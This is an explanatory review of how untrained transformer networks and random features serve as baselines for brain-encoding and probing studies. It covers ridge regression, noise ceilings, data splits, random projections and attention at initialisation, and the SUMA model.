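# Untrained networks and random features as baselines for brain-encoding and probing claims

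## How brain encoding, probing and untrained baselines work

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations. Neuroscientists use these activations to predict a person's brain responses as they read or hear the same text. The regression that makes the prediction is called an encoding model, and its accuracy on new responses is called the language model's brain score. Some researchers take a high brain score as evidence that the language model and the brain process language in related ways.

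*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) found that language models had above-chance brain scores even when their weights still had their random starting values. Probes, which are small classifiers that read a property such as part of speech from a model's activations, also extract a good deal from random networks. A brain score or a probe's accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without running the same procedure on an untrained network. The individual steps of the procedure help explain these results, because one of them involves learning from data even when the network is untrained.

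### One sentence through an encoding analysis

In these experiments, participants read sentences such as "Beekeeping encourages the conservation of local habitats." The sentence stays on a screen for four seconds while an fMRI scanner measures blood oxygenation, a slow and indirect trace of neural activity, in thousands of small cubes of brain tissue (voxels). Each participant reads the sentence three times, and averaging the three responses gives one number per voxel. The analysts then keep only voxels in the language network, which they identify in a separate test as those that respond more strongly to sentences than to strings of nonwords.

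The language model receives the same sentence and any text that came before it in the passage. Its tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Most of this dispute centres on GPT2-XL, a 2019 model that is tiny next to current ones. It passes a vector of 1,600 numbers for each token through 48 layers. The analyst picks one layer, records its activations, and later repeats the analysis for the other layers.

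That leaves 1,600 numbers for each token but only one brain response per voxel for the whole sentence, so the analyst has to pool the token vectors. Last-token pooling keeps only the vector of the final token, here the full stop. Mean pooling averages the vectors of all the sentence's tokens, and sum pooling adds them. Summing has a physiological rationale because the blood response to a sentence is roughly the accumulated response to its words. But the sum also tends to grow with the number of tokens, so the features can encode sentence length.

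The choice of pooling method can change the result of a comparison between models. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) compared unidirectional transformers, in which a token can draw only on earlier tokens, with bidirectional ones, in which it can also draw on later tokens. With last-token pooling, the unidirectional model predicted brain responses significantly better in 51.1% of the pairings. With mean or sum pooling, that figure fell below 10%.

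Next comes the regression. Stack the pooled vectors of all the training sentences into a matrix $X$, one row per sentence, and let $y$ hold one voxel's responses to those sentences. With both centred on zero, ridge regression picks the weights $w$ that minimise

$$\lVert y - Xw \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_2^2 ,$$

and for any $\lambda > 0$ the solution is

$$\hat{w} = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y .$$

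The first term in the objective measures the misfit on the training sentences. The second penalizes large weights, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Ordinary least squares omits the penalty. The penalty matters here because the larger of the two reading experiments has only 384 sentences, far fewer than the 1,600 features. Ordinary least squares can therefore fit the training responses exactly, including their noise, which worsens its predictions for new sentences. Schrimpf and colleagues still used ordinary least squares. Most encoding studies use ridge regression and choose $\lambda$ by trying a range of values on a validation portion of the training data.

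The analyst fits a separate regression for every voxel. For the 384-sentence experiment, that means 12,155 voxels with 1,600 weights each, or more than 19 million fitted weights. "Untrained" therefore describes only the network, because the linear readout is always fitted to brain data. The readout can use any regularity in the random activations that happens to correlate with the responses.

Schrimpf and colleagues fitted their regressions on 80% of the sentences, predicted the responses to the other 20%, and repeated this five times with a different fifth left out. They scored the predictions with Pearson's correlation, $r$, which measures whether predictions and responses rise and fall together. The alternative is the variance explained out of sample:

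$$R^2_{\text{oos}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y}_{\text{train}})^2} .$$

Here $i$ runs over the test sentences, $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction for sentence $i$, and $\bar{y}_{\text{train}}$ is the voxel's average response in the training data. A value of zero means the predictions were no better than guessing that average every time, and a negative value means they were worse.

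The correlation $r$ and $R^2_{\text{oos}}$ can disagree badly. Suppose a voxel's held-out responses are 2, 4 and 6, the training average is 4, and the predictions are 1, 2 and 3. The correlation is perfect, but the squared errors add up to 14, compared with 8 for always predicting the training average, so $R^2_{\text{oos}}$ is −0.75. Analyses that divide explained variance between sets of features use $R^2_{\text{oos}}$ because, unlike $r$, it can represent a fraction of variance.

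Brain recordings are noisy, so even an ideal model could not reach $r = 1$. A noise ceiling is an estimate of the best score that the data allow, and many papers report $r$ divided by this ceiling. The resulting headline percentages are much easier to misread than the raw correlations. Schrimpf and colleagues estimated their ceiling by predicting one participant's responses from those of the other participants and extrapolating to an infinitely large pool of people. For the beekeeping data they got 0.32, so a raw correlation of 0.16 becomes a score of 50%, and a score near 100% means a raw correlation of about 0.32, which explains roughly a tenth of the variance.

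There are other ways to get a ceiling. *Low-Rank Tensor Encoding Models Decompose Natural Speech Comprehension Processes* derives one from responses to five repetitions of the same story. Hosseini, Schrimpf and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language*, acknowledge that the right method is still an open question. The choice of method matters less when comparing trained and untrained networks on one dataset, because dividing both scores by the same ceiling doesn't change their ratio.

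The last step reduces thousands of voxel scores to one. Schrimpf and colleagues took the median over each participant's voxels, then the median over participants, and reported the best-performing layer. Picking the best of 48 layers by test score somewhat inflates a model's result. Hadidi and colleagues did the same so that their results would be comparable, and they chose from the same number of settings for their simple baselines. They got nearly identical results when they used validation data to choose instead.

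### Probing and decoding

Probing is the same operation with a linguistic label in place of the voxel's response. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, writes $f_l(x)$ for the activations at layer $l$ when a model $f$ receives the input $x$. A probe is then a classifier

$$g : f_l(x) \mapsto \hat{z} ,$$

where $\hat{z}$ is its guess at a property $z$, such as a part-of-speech tag. The analyst leaves $f$ as it is, trains $g$ on annotated examples and reports its accuracy on a test set. Given the vector for "encourages" in the beekeeping sentence, a good part-of-speech probe outputs "verb".

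Belinkov gives the hypothetical example of a probe that scores 87.8, which can't be judged high or low without a comparison. One option is to train the same probe on a randomised version of the model and compare the scores. Even a much higher score on the original model would not show that the model uses the probed property, because the analyst trains the probe separately from the model's own task.

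Decoding runs in the opposite direction, from brain activity to the stimulus or some property of it. The beekeeping recordings come from a decoding study, *Toward a universal decoder of linguistic meaning from brain activation* (Pereira, Lou and colleagues, 2018), which predicted GloVe vectors from voxel activity. GloVe vectors are static word embeddings, which means each word has one fixed list of numbers, in this case 300, computed from the words that occur near it in a very large body of text. The study fitted a separate ridge regression for each of the 300 dimensions, with voxels as the columns of $X$.

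They trained this decoder on scans of people thinking about 180 single words and then applied it to scans of people reading sentences. To score it, they took pairs of sentences and checked whether the decoded vectors matched the right sentences better than the wrong ones, so guessing would score 50%. In the larger experiment, average accuracy was 81% for pairs of sentences on different topics and 68% for pairs from the same passage.

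### What an untrained network keeps and lacks

An untrained model has the same tokenizer and architecture as its trained counterpart, including the number of layers, the vector sizes and the restrictions on which tokens can influence which. Software draws its starting weights according to an initialisation rule. The baseline still contains a little information about language, because the tokenizer's designers derived its word pieces from the statistics of real text.

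An untrained network lacks everything that training would have put into its weights. After training, a model's vectors for "clarinet" and "accordion" are typically closer to each other than either is to "butterfly". In a network with independently drawn random word vectors, any such closeness is due to chance. Because the draw varies, Hadidi and colleagues averaged their untrained results over five random seeds. The method used to initialize the weights can matter more than the particular draw. Hosseini and colleagues got scores well above chance with GPT-2's standard starting weights, but around zero when they drew all the weights from a single normal distribution.

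### The three datasets

Most of the dispute turns on three sets of recordings, which the literature names after the first author and year of the original study.

| | Pereira2018 | Fedorenko2016 | Blank2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | fMRI | Electrodes on the surface of the brain | fMRI |
| Participants | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Material | 384 and 243 sentences in short passages, read | 52 eight-word sentences, read | 8 stories, heard |
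| Unit of response | Sentence | Word | Two seconds of story |
| Responses per site | 384 and 243 | 416 | 1,317 |
| Sites in the language network | 13,553 voxels | 97 electrodes | 60 regions |
| Noise ceiling ($r$) | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Pereira2018 combines two experiments that share some participants. One uses 96 encyclopaedia-style passages of four sentences each. The other uses 72 passages of three or four sentences, some of them short narratives. Each experiment covers 24 topics, with several passages per topic. The musical instruments topic, for example, has one passage each on the clarinet, the accordion, the piano and the violin. Schrimpf and colleagues gave this dataset the most weight because its responses were the most reliable.

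The Fedorenko2016 data come from epilepsy patients who had electrodes on the cortex for medical reasons. They read sentences such as "The red balloon rose up into the clouds" one word at a time, while the electrodes recorded high-frequency activity that closely tracks the firing of the neurons underneath. In *Neural correlate of the construction of sentence meaning*, Fedorenko, Scott and colleagues (2016) found that in many electrodes this activity rose steadily over the eight words of a sentence but not over eight nonwords. They interpret the rise as the build-up of a complex meaning. Whether or not they are right, an encoding model whose only feature is a word's position in the sentence will predict part of the response. The data also depend heavily on one patient, who had 47 of the 97 electrodes.

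The Blank2014 recordings come from *A functional dissociation between language and multiple-demand systems* (Blank, Kanwisher and Fedorenko, 2014), which studied whether language regions are distinct from regions that many kinds of task engage. Participants listened to stories of about five minutes each, adapted from fairy tales and short stories. The scanner took an image every two seconds, and analysts pair each image with the words heard about four seconds earlier because the blood response is delayed. Blank2014 is the weakest of the datasets. The best model that Schrimpf and colleagues tested reached 32% of a ceiling of 0.20, which is a raw correlation of about 0.06. With so little variance to explain, estimates of the share that a feature accounts for are unstable.

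All three datasets are small by current standards. Many recent encoding studies use more engaging stories and record either far more data per person or far more people, so results from these three datasets may not carry over to those studies.

### Shuffled and contiguous splits

An encoding model has to predict responses to held-out text, which can be chosen with a contiguous or a shuffled split. The clarinet passage in Pereira2018, for example, has four sentences. A contiguous split puts all four in the training data or all four in the test data. A shuffled split assigns sentences without regard to passage, so the first and third may end up in the training data and the second in the test data.

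The difference matters because brain responses close together in time resemble each other, partly for reasons unrelated to the text, and sentences within a passage start only eight seconds apart. Suppose a voxel's response happens to be high throughout the clarinet passage, and the network's activations for the four sentences are more similar to one another than to those for other passages. This similarity arises easily when the network receives the earlier sentences as context. Under a shuffled split, the regression can learn the high response from the first and third sentences and predict it for the second. The prediction can be accurate even if the activations encode nothing about clarinets or language.

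Under a contiguous split, the training data contain no other sentence from the clarinet passage, so the regression must rely on something that passage shares with different passages. That could be word meaning or syntax, but it could also be a sentence's position in its passage or the number of words in it.

One argument for shuffled splits is that the training data then cover a wider range of meanings. Hadidi and colleagues got most of that benefit with contiguous splits by testing on at most one passage per topic at a time. When the clarinet passage is in the test set, for example, the accordion, piano and violin passages stay in the training set. For Fedorenko2016 they held out four whole sentences at a time, and for Blank2014 one whole story.

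They reviewed the literature and found eight studies that used shuffled splits, only one of which clearly stated the choice. Seven of the eight, including the study by Schrimpf and colleagues, used the datasets described here. Of 28 studies on other datasets, only one shuffled its data. The untrained scores that started the argument therefore come from a setting where a network can do well just by giving neighbouring sentences similar activations.

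## What an untrained transformer keeps of its input

An untrained network's weights are random but fixed, so the same text always produces the same activations, and different texts almost always produce different ones. A linear encoding model or probe can often use these differences, because several properties of a text remain easy to recover with linear regression after passing through random weights.

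### Word identity

GPT-2 first looks up each token's vector in a table of about 50,000 rows. In an untrained GPT2-XL, each row holds 1,600 independent random numbers with an average of zero, so any two rows are almost perpendicular. Their cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones) averages zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{1600} = 0.025$.

When word vectors are nearly perpendicular, a regression can in effect use them as a lookup table, with one entry for each word in the training data. For example, if a voxel responds strongly to "habitats" and weakly to "the", the regression can use weights that give a high value when multiplied with the vector for "habitats" and a low value with the vector for "the", and fitting one word hardly affects the other. If the training data contain no more than 1,600 different tokens, some set of weights gives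 each token exactly the value the analyst wants.

The same method works for linguistic labels. Ware (2024), in *The Hidden Knowledge of Untrained Neural Language Models*, ran 7,958 words from an annotated corpus through trained and untrained GPT-2 models and fitted linear readouts for various word features. The untrained activations predicted many of them, especially part of speech and the frequency of words and short word sequences, though less well than the trained activations did. Ware's cross-validation split individual occurrences of words between training and test data, so a common word would appear in both. A readout that has learned to label the vector for "the" as "determiner" will be right the next time "the" appears.

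Ware also found that untrained activations predicted features of the next word better than features of the previous one. A lookup table could account for some of this, since "the" usually comes before a noun or an adjective and the readout can learn that from its training examples. The untrained models' predictions of word features got worse in deeper layers, as one would expect if each layer mixes other material into the token's own vector.

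### Distances between sentences

To represent a sentence, the analyst must combine its token vectors into one. The simplest way is to sum them at the input layer, ignoring position for now. Let $c$ be the vector of 50,000 token counts for the sentence, and let $E$ be the lookup table of random token vectors. The sum is then $E^\top c$. This is a random projection, since it multiplies the counts by a random matrix that reduces them from 50,000 dimensions to 1,600.

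One might expect that to destroy most of the information about which sentences resemble which. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma shows that it need not. In the version proved by Dasgupta and Gupta (2003), in *An Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Johnson and Lindenstrauss*, we choose a tolerance $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1 and take any $n$ points in a space of any dimension. If

$$k \ge \frac{4 \ln n}{\varepsilon^2/2 - \varepsilon^3/3},$$

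then there is a map $f$ into $k$ dimensions such that, for every pair of points $u$ and $v$,

$$(1-\varepsilon)\lVert u-v\rVert^2 \le \lVert f(u)-f(v)\rVert^2 \le (1+\varepsilon)\lVert u-v\rVert^2 .$$

In the proof, $f$ is a random projection followed by rescaling. The bound grows with the logarithm of the number of points and does not depend on the original number of dimensions. According to scikit-learn's *Random Projection* guide, 663 dimensions are enough for a million points at a tolerance of 50%.

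The larger Pereira2018 experiment has 384 sentences. For a tolerance of 20%, the bound is

$$k \ge \frac{4 \ln 384}{0.2^2/2 - 0.2^3/3} = \frac{23.80}{0.01733} \approx 1{,}373 ,$$

and GPT2-XL has 1,600 dimensions. There is a catch, which is that at the minimum $k$ the proof only promises that a single random draw works with probability at least $1/n$. Dasgupta and Gupta get round this by repeating the draw. Nobody redraws a language model's embeddings until the distances come out right, but the extra dimensions do much the same job. With 1,600 of them, the same argument gives a single draw a better than 90% chance of keeping all 73,536 pairwise distances within the tolerance.

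The typical error is also far smaller than 20%. Each random direction gives a noisy estimate of a vector's length, and combining many of these estimates gives a reliable one, as Achlioptas explains in *Database-friendly Random Projections*. With 1,600 normally distributed directions, the squared distance between a given pair is usually off by about 3.5%. Achlioptas also proved that a matrix of randomly chosen plus and minus ones works just as well as one of normally distributed numbers.

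The beekeeping sentence has seven different words. If another seven-word sentence shares only "the" and "of" with it, each sentence has five words that the other lacks, so the squared distance between their word counts is 10. For a seven-word sentence with no words in common, it is 14. Typical errors of 3.5% change these distances by less than 0.5, so the sentence with the shared words almost certainly stays closer.

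This matters because ridge regression depends on the training sentences only through how they relate to one another. Its prediction for a new sentence with features $x_*$ can be written as

$$\hat{y}_* = x_*^\top X^\top (XX^\top + \lambda I)^{-1} y ,$$

where the features appear only in products between pairs of sentences. With centred features, the pairwise distances determine those products. So a ridge regression on 1,600 random features makes roughly the same predictions as one on 50,000 word counts, as long as the penalty is large enough that small errors in the distances don't matter.

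The lemma is about linear projections, so it applies to summed input vectors. It doesn't cover the attention, normalisation and nonlinear functions in a 48-layer transformer, which need separate arguments.

### Context as a running average

Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. At each position $i$, an attention head computes a query vector $q_i$, and at each position $j$ it computes a key vector $k_j$ and a value vector $v_j$. Each comes from multiplying the token's current vector by a weight matrix. In a unidirectional model, position $i$ then receives a weighted sum of the values at positions 1 to $i$, with weights

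$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_h})} ,$$

where $d_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors.

Attention weights can be very uneven in a trained network because some keys match the query better than others, but nothing in an untrained network makes particular keys match. *Effective Theory of Transformers at Initialization* (2023) shows that the query–key product averages zero when the two weight matrices are independent draws with mean zero. If all the products were exactly zero, every attention weight would be $1/i$. In *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023) simulated a layer the size of the smallest GPT-2's, with its usual starting weights, and found attention spread almost evenly over 512 positions.

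How evenly an untrained transformer spreads its attention depends on the scale of its weights. GPT-2's initial weights have a standard deviation of 0.02, which in GPT2-XL gives the attention scores (the terms inside the exponential) a standard deviation of about 0.64. A token whose score is one standard deviation above average then gets $e^{0.64} \approx 1.9$ times the weight of an average token, so attention is only roughly uniform.

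With uniform weights, the output of attention at position $i$ is

$$o_i \approx W \cdot \frac{1}{i} \sum_{j \le i} x_j ,$$

where $x_j$ is the normalised vector of token $j$ and $W$ combines the random value and output matrices. Each position therefore receives a random projection of the average of all the tokens so far, including its own. The network also adds $o_i$ to the vector that was already there, through what is called a residual connection, so the token's own vector survives alongside the average.

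Stacking layers makes the average lopsided. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, worked out the pattern for an idealised transformer that has only uniform attention and residual connections. The first token is part of every average, and the second layer averages those averages, so early tokens get counted again and again. The arithmetic is easy to follow for the last of four tokens:

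| Share of influence on position 4 | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of averaging | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Two layers of averaging | 52% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| Two layers, each giving half its weight to a residual connection | 26% | 19% | 16% | 39% |

Real untrained networks behave much like this. In a 24-layer Qwen2 model with random weights, Chowdhury measured how strongly the output at the last of 2,048 positions responded to small changes at each earlier one. The ranking of positions correlated at 0.99 with the formula, and GPT-2 showed the same shape. However, a readout may not be able to recover everything the output is sensitive to.

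Running averages also make neighbouring positions similar. If the token vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the average of the first $m$ and the average of the first $n$, with $m < n$, have a cosine similarity of $\sqrt{m/n}$. That is 0.95 for positions 10 and 11, and 0.5 for positions 10 and 40. In *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025) measured this in untrained six-layer networks by counting how often the nearer of two earlier positions had the vector more similar to the current position's. At the input, this happened about half the time, as expected by chance. After one layer of attention, it happened 97% to 99% of the time. The pattern broke down when they drew the starting weights with a standard deviation of 0.2 instead of 0.02.

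Suppose the four sentences of the clarinet passage from Pereira2018 are equally long, and the network receives the earlier sentences as context. The running averages at the ends of the second and third sentences then have a similarity of $\sqrt{2/3} \approx 0.82$, because the third average includes everything in the second. Two passages with no words in common would have a similarity near zero. An untrained network therefore gives neighbouring sentences similar vectors, which raises its brain-encoding score under a shuffled split.

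### Position

GPT-2 has a second table, with one vector for each position in the input, and adds the position's vector to the token's. These vectors are also random before training. A regression can learn a response for "position 12" in the same way it learns one for "habitats".

With the input table alone, the regression would learn nothing about position 13 from position 12, because the two random vectors are unrelated. But near-uniform attention gives each activation a running average that includes the position vectors so far. The position part of this average is the same for every text, and the average of vectors 1 to 12 is very similar to the average of vectors 1 to 13. After one layer, every activation therefore carries a signal of its position that varies smoothly along the input.

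Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) point out in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* that summing token vectors over a sentence gives a signal for the sentence's place in its passage. If the opening sentences of two passages have 10 and 12 tokens, both sums contain position vectors 1 to 10, so their position parts have a similarity of about 0.91. The first and second sentences of a passage share no position vectors. Later sentences at the same place in different passages overlap less than opening sentences do, because differences in the length of earlier sentences shift their starting positions.

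Many newer models, including Qwen2, use rotary encodings instead of a table of position vectors, rotating the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. Chowdhury shows that this rotation does not change the average attention pattern in an untrained network, because rotating a random vector gives another random vector. An untrained model with rotary encodings lacks GPT-2's most direct source of position information.

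An untrained transformer still keeps some information about position when it has no position encoding. Chi and colleagues fed random vectors into such a model and trained a small probe to predict the position of each output. The probe did better than always guessing the middle, and it improved when the transformer had more layers. Chi and colleagues attribute this to the variance of an average of $m$ independent vectors, which is proportional to $1/m$, so the attention output shrinks at later positions. This works only in unidirectional models, because in a bidirectional model every position averages over the whole input and the variance is the same everywhere. The probe also contained a nonlinear step. The regressions in encoding studies are linear and can't directly read a vector's size when its direction is random, so this signal may be less useful to them.

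### Sentence length

After attention, each layer passes every token's vector through a small two-stage network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Between the two stages, GPT-2 applies a function called GELU:

$$\mathrm{GELU}(x) = x\,\Phi(x) ,$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. GELU lets positive numbers through nearly intact and shrinks negative ones towards zero. An input of 1 comes out as 0.84 and an input of −1 as −0.16. The inputs average zero, but the outputs average 0.34.

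Feghhi and colleagues trace the readability of sentence length to this asymmetry. The inputs to GELU in an untrained network are roughly normal with mean zero, so the outputs have a positive mean. The second stage of the MLP multiplies them by a random matrix, which turns that mean into a fixed vector. Call it $b$. Every token's activation then consists of $b$ plus a part that depends on the token and its context. Adding up a sentence of $n$ tokens gives

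$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (b + r_i) = n\,b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i ,$$

where $r_i$ is the part specific to token $i$. The first term grows in proportion to $n$. The second grows more slowly, roughly as $\sqrt{n}$ if the parts are independent, because they partly cancel. A regression that looks along the direction of $b$ can therefore read off the number of tokens. With mean pooling, the same $b$ appears in every sentence however long it is, and centring the features removes it.

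The input layer comes before any GELU, so it encodes length less well. A regression could still count tokens there by giving each token in its training data a value of 1, but it would miss any new tokens.

Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) provide independent evidence for the shared direction in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, although they did not study sentence length. They fed unrelated random sequences into untrained 12-layer networks and compared the final vectors. The average cosine similarity was 0.46 with the full architecture, 0.25 with only the MLPs, and practically zero with only attention. Using a symmetric function in a simplified MLP also reduced the similarity to about zero.

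Attention can't create the shared direction, but it strengthens it, because averaging preserves what the tokens have in common and cancels much of the rest. Li and colleagues calculated the effect for a simplified network with ReLU, a cruder relative of GELU that sets negative numbers to zero. One such MLP gives unrelated vectors an expected similarity of $1/\pi \approx 0.32$. Averaging over $T$ tokens raises that to

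$$\frac{T}{T + \pi - 1} ,$$

which is 0.98 for 128 tokens.

The scale of the weights also matters. GELU is almost a straight line near zero, so its outputs have a noticeable mean only if its inputs are spread widely enough. In the networks that Li and colleagues studied, layer normalisation provides that spread by rescaling each vector before the MLP. The inputs had a standard deviation of 0.55 with layer normalisation and about 0.011 without it, where GELU was close to symmetric. This sensitivity may partly explain why Hosseini, Schrimpf and colleagues lost their untrained scores when they changed the initialisation.

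### A trained readout on a fixed random network

Researchers used random networks to generate features long before anyone compared language models with brains. Jaeger (2001), in *The "echo state" approach to analysing and training recurrent neural networks*, introduced a method that trains only the weights leading to a network's output units. The rest of the network has random connections that stay fixed, and it is recurrent, so its activity at each moment feeds into its activity at the next. Maass and colleagues described a similar scheme in 2002 using simulated spiking neurons. The general approach is called reservoir computing.

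The fixed network, or reservoir, turns the recent history of its input into many different mixtures. Some of these will happen to be useful for the task, and training the readout only requires finding a good combination. Jaeger explains in *Adaptive Nonlinear System Identification with Echo State Networks* that finding the best output weights is an ordinary least-squares problem with a single solution.

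An encoding model built on an untrained transformer has the same two parts, with the transformer as the reservoir and the regression as the readout. Lin, Zhu and Schuler (2025) make this comparison in *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data*. On their account, the random units capture ways in which a sequence depends on its own past, and the regression uses them. A larger reservoir also gives the regression more features, which complicates comparisons between models of different widths.

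The analogy is loose in one respect, because the trace of an old input fades from an echo state network as new inputs arrive, while an untrained transformer attends to all of its input so far at every position. The first token has less influence as the text gets longer, but it remains among the most influential tokens.

### What random weights cannot supply

An untrained network's word vectors don't reflect similarity of meaning. On average, its vector for "violin" is no closer to its vector for "fiddle" than to its vector for "Tuesday". If a regression learns from the training sentences that a voxel responds strongly to "violin", it can use this to predict responses to new sentences that contain "violin", but not to sentences that contain "fiddle" instead. With GloVe vectors, what the regression learns about one word carries over to the other.

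The tokenizer is a partial exception. If it splits "beekeeping" and "beekeeper" into pieces and the first piece is the same, the words share the vector for that piece, which preserves a little of their similarity. This depends on shared spelling, so it doesn't help with synonyms like "violin" and "fiddle".

Context can produce a more misleading similarity. Passages about violins and fiddles are both likely to mention strings and bows. These shared words alone make their running averages more similar than those of two passages on unrelated topics, so it may look as if the network has grouped them by meaning. A plain word count would show the same similarity.

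An untrained transformer also represents relations between words poorly. To work out who barked in "the dog that chased the cat barked", a reader has to connect "barked" with "dog" and skip over "cat", which is closer. Roughly uniform attention averages the two nouns together, and any difference in how much attention each receives is due to the random weights. The uneven weighting of early and late tokens leaves traces of word order, but the network has not learned to link those traces to grammatical roles.

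Trained embeddings are the other way similarity of meaning can enter a random network. Some researchers keep a model's trained word vectors and randomise everything above them. In such a network, "violin" and "fiddle" start out close together, and the random layers preserve much of that closeness, as they do other distances. The network's score then reflects a large amount of learned information about words, so it can't stand in for the score of a fully untrained model.

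## The view that architecture alone is brain-like

Random weights preserve enough information about a text for an encoding model to use. Some researchers go further and conclude from the scores of untrained networks that the transformer's architecture resembles the brain's way of combining words, which would make a network partly brain-like before training.

### Forty-three architectures before training

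Schrimpf and colleagues scored 43 language models on Pereira2018, Fedorenko2016 and Blank2014. The models included static word embeddings, recurrent networks and many transformers. The embeddings generally did poorly. Trained GPT2-XL did best overall and came close to the noise ceiling on the two reading datasets. Architectural traits such as the number of layers predicted which models had high brain scores, but training data size and vocabulary size did not.

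They then scored all 43 models with random starting weights. Several did well above chance, and across models the untrained scores correlated with the trained ones at r = 0.74. This correlation would be expected if training refines something the architecture already provides, but the models differ in many ways at once, and any difference that training leaves unchanged could also produce it. Wide vectors and access to earlier words are two such traits, and neither is specific to brains.

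Schrimpf and colleagues tested whether a large number of features is enough by giving each word a random vector as wide as GPT2-XL's, with no influence from context. This random embedding averaged below 15% of the ceiling, so width alone can't explain the scores. But the embedding also lacked any information about the preceding words, which even a crude average would supply, so the test doesn't show that the transformer's architecture in particular is responsible.

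They also checked how many words and phrases the training and test sentences shared. The overlap was low, especially for two- and three-word sequences, which makes it less likely that the regression was just matching repeated wording. But sentences with no phrases in common can still come from the same passage and the same stretch of scanning.

The untrained models' scores could also come entirely from the fitted readout. To check this, Schrimpf and colleagues compared models and brains with representational dissimilarity matrices (RDMs), which need no regression. An RDM lists how much the responses to each pair of stimuli differ. The analyst computes one for the model and one for the brain, then correlates them. The untrained models' scores on this measure agreed with their regression scores. The researchers also trained a linear readout on the untrained networks to predict the next word,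 and the results varied across models in a similar way to the brain scores.

### How much training added

Later papers describe the gap between trained and untrained models in this study quite differently. Pasquiou et al., in *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal*, put the average improvement from training at around 50%. Of two papers from one group, both discussed below, one calls untrained models "about half as brain-like" as trained ones, and the other calls them "nearly as brain-like".

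In the original paper, untrained GPT2-XL averaged about 51% of the ceiling over the three datasets, "only ∼20% lower than the trained network". The 20% seems to mean percentage points, because the trained network came close to 100% on two datasets and reached 32% on the third, which averages somewhere in the seventies. Across all the models, training improved scores by 53% on average. If a model's score rises by 53%, from 40 to 61 for example, the untrained model was already about two thirds as good as the trained one, which is more than "about half" but less than "nearly" as good.

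Training helped most on Pereira2018, the most reliable of the three datasets. On Fedorenko2016 and Blank2014, it sometimes made no difference, and it lowered some models' scores. Averaging over all three therefore understates the effect of training on Pereira2018.

### Evolution and learning

Schrimpf and colleagues interpret the result by comparing model training to a child's learning of language, and the invention of better architectures to evolution. If the comparison holds, the human cortex may already have a structure rich enough for the child to learn quickly. They suggest that selective breeding with genetic modification may be a closer comparison than evolution, because engineers change a design on purpose and keep the changes that work.

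Engineers kept the transformer architecture because its trained versions predicted text well, so language may have influenced even an untrained transformer through its designers' choices. Schrimpf and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to remove this influence completely.

They also speculate that attention might work like the pooling in vision networks, which combines nearby signals at several scales. A random transformer would then compute smoothed averages of word embeddings over shorter and longer stretches of text, and these averages might capture the gist of a passage, which readers also seem to track. One weakness is that this explanation relies on embeddings that already capture the meaning and grammar of words, while the embeddings in a fully untrained GPT-2 are random.

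Research on evolution also suggests that an untrained transformer is a poor stand-in for a newborn's brain. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) contrasts brains, which natural selection has optimised before any learning starts, with neural networks, which often start from a random state without prior knowledge. *Evolutionary Pruning of Language Models for Finetuning in the Low Data Regime* (2025) makes the analogy more literal by adding an evolutionary phase before learning, in which the model has access to far more text than any person could read. Evolution in this version passes on information about language, which random weights lack.

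### An untrained model built piece by piece

Schrimpf and colleagues proposed testing their idea with models that simply average word embeddings at different scales. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, including Schrimpf, ran a similar test in *Brain-Like Language Processing via a Shallow Untrained Multihead Attention Network* (2024), which is the most developed case for the view.

They first changed how a model's features are chosen. The usual method picks the layer with the highest brain score. They instead used the test that neuroscientists use to find the language network, giving each model a set of sentences and a set of nonword strings. They ran a t-test on each unit to measure how much more it responded to the sentences, and kept the 4,096 most selective units. The candidates came from four points in every layer, for a total of 524,288 units in LLaMA-2-7B, a 2023 model from Meta. This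 method selects the same number of features from every model without using any brain data.

In a network with random weights, a unit can prefer sentences to nonwords only because of the tokens they contain. The tokenizer keeps a common word such as "dog" whole but splits "blork" into pieces, so sentences and nonwords use different rows of the embedding lookup table.

AlKhamissi and colleagues then took a single untrained LLaMA layer apart and measured the brain score of each partial version:

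- The vector of the last token alone scored close to zero, and adding an MLP didn't help.
- Attention, which lets the last token draw on the earlier ones, raised the score above those of some trained models.
- A plain average of all the token vectors came close to the score with attention.
- Position encodings and an MLP on top of attention brought no further gain.
- More attention heads raised the score considerably, up to about 512 heads in a network with vectors of 4,096 numbers.
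- Passing the output through the same weights a second time raised it again.
- A tokenizer that splits rare words into pieces did better than one that treats every word as a unit.

"Brain-Like Language Processing via a Shallow Untrained Multihead Attention Network" attributes the brain alignment of untrained language models to two components, tokenization and multi-head attention. The resulting model, SUMA, applies layer normalisation and multi-head attention twice with the same random weights.

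They attribute the effect of tokenization to word frequency. Byte-pair encoding, the method behind the better tokenizer, builds its vocabulary from letter sequences common in real text. Rare words therefore take more tokens than frequent ones, and word frequency also affects how people read. But this means one of the two credited components was itself derived from language data.

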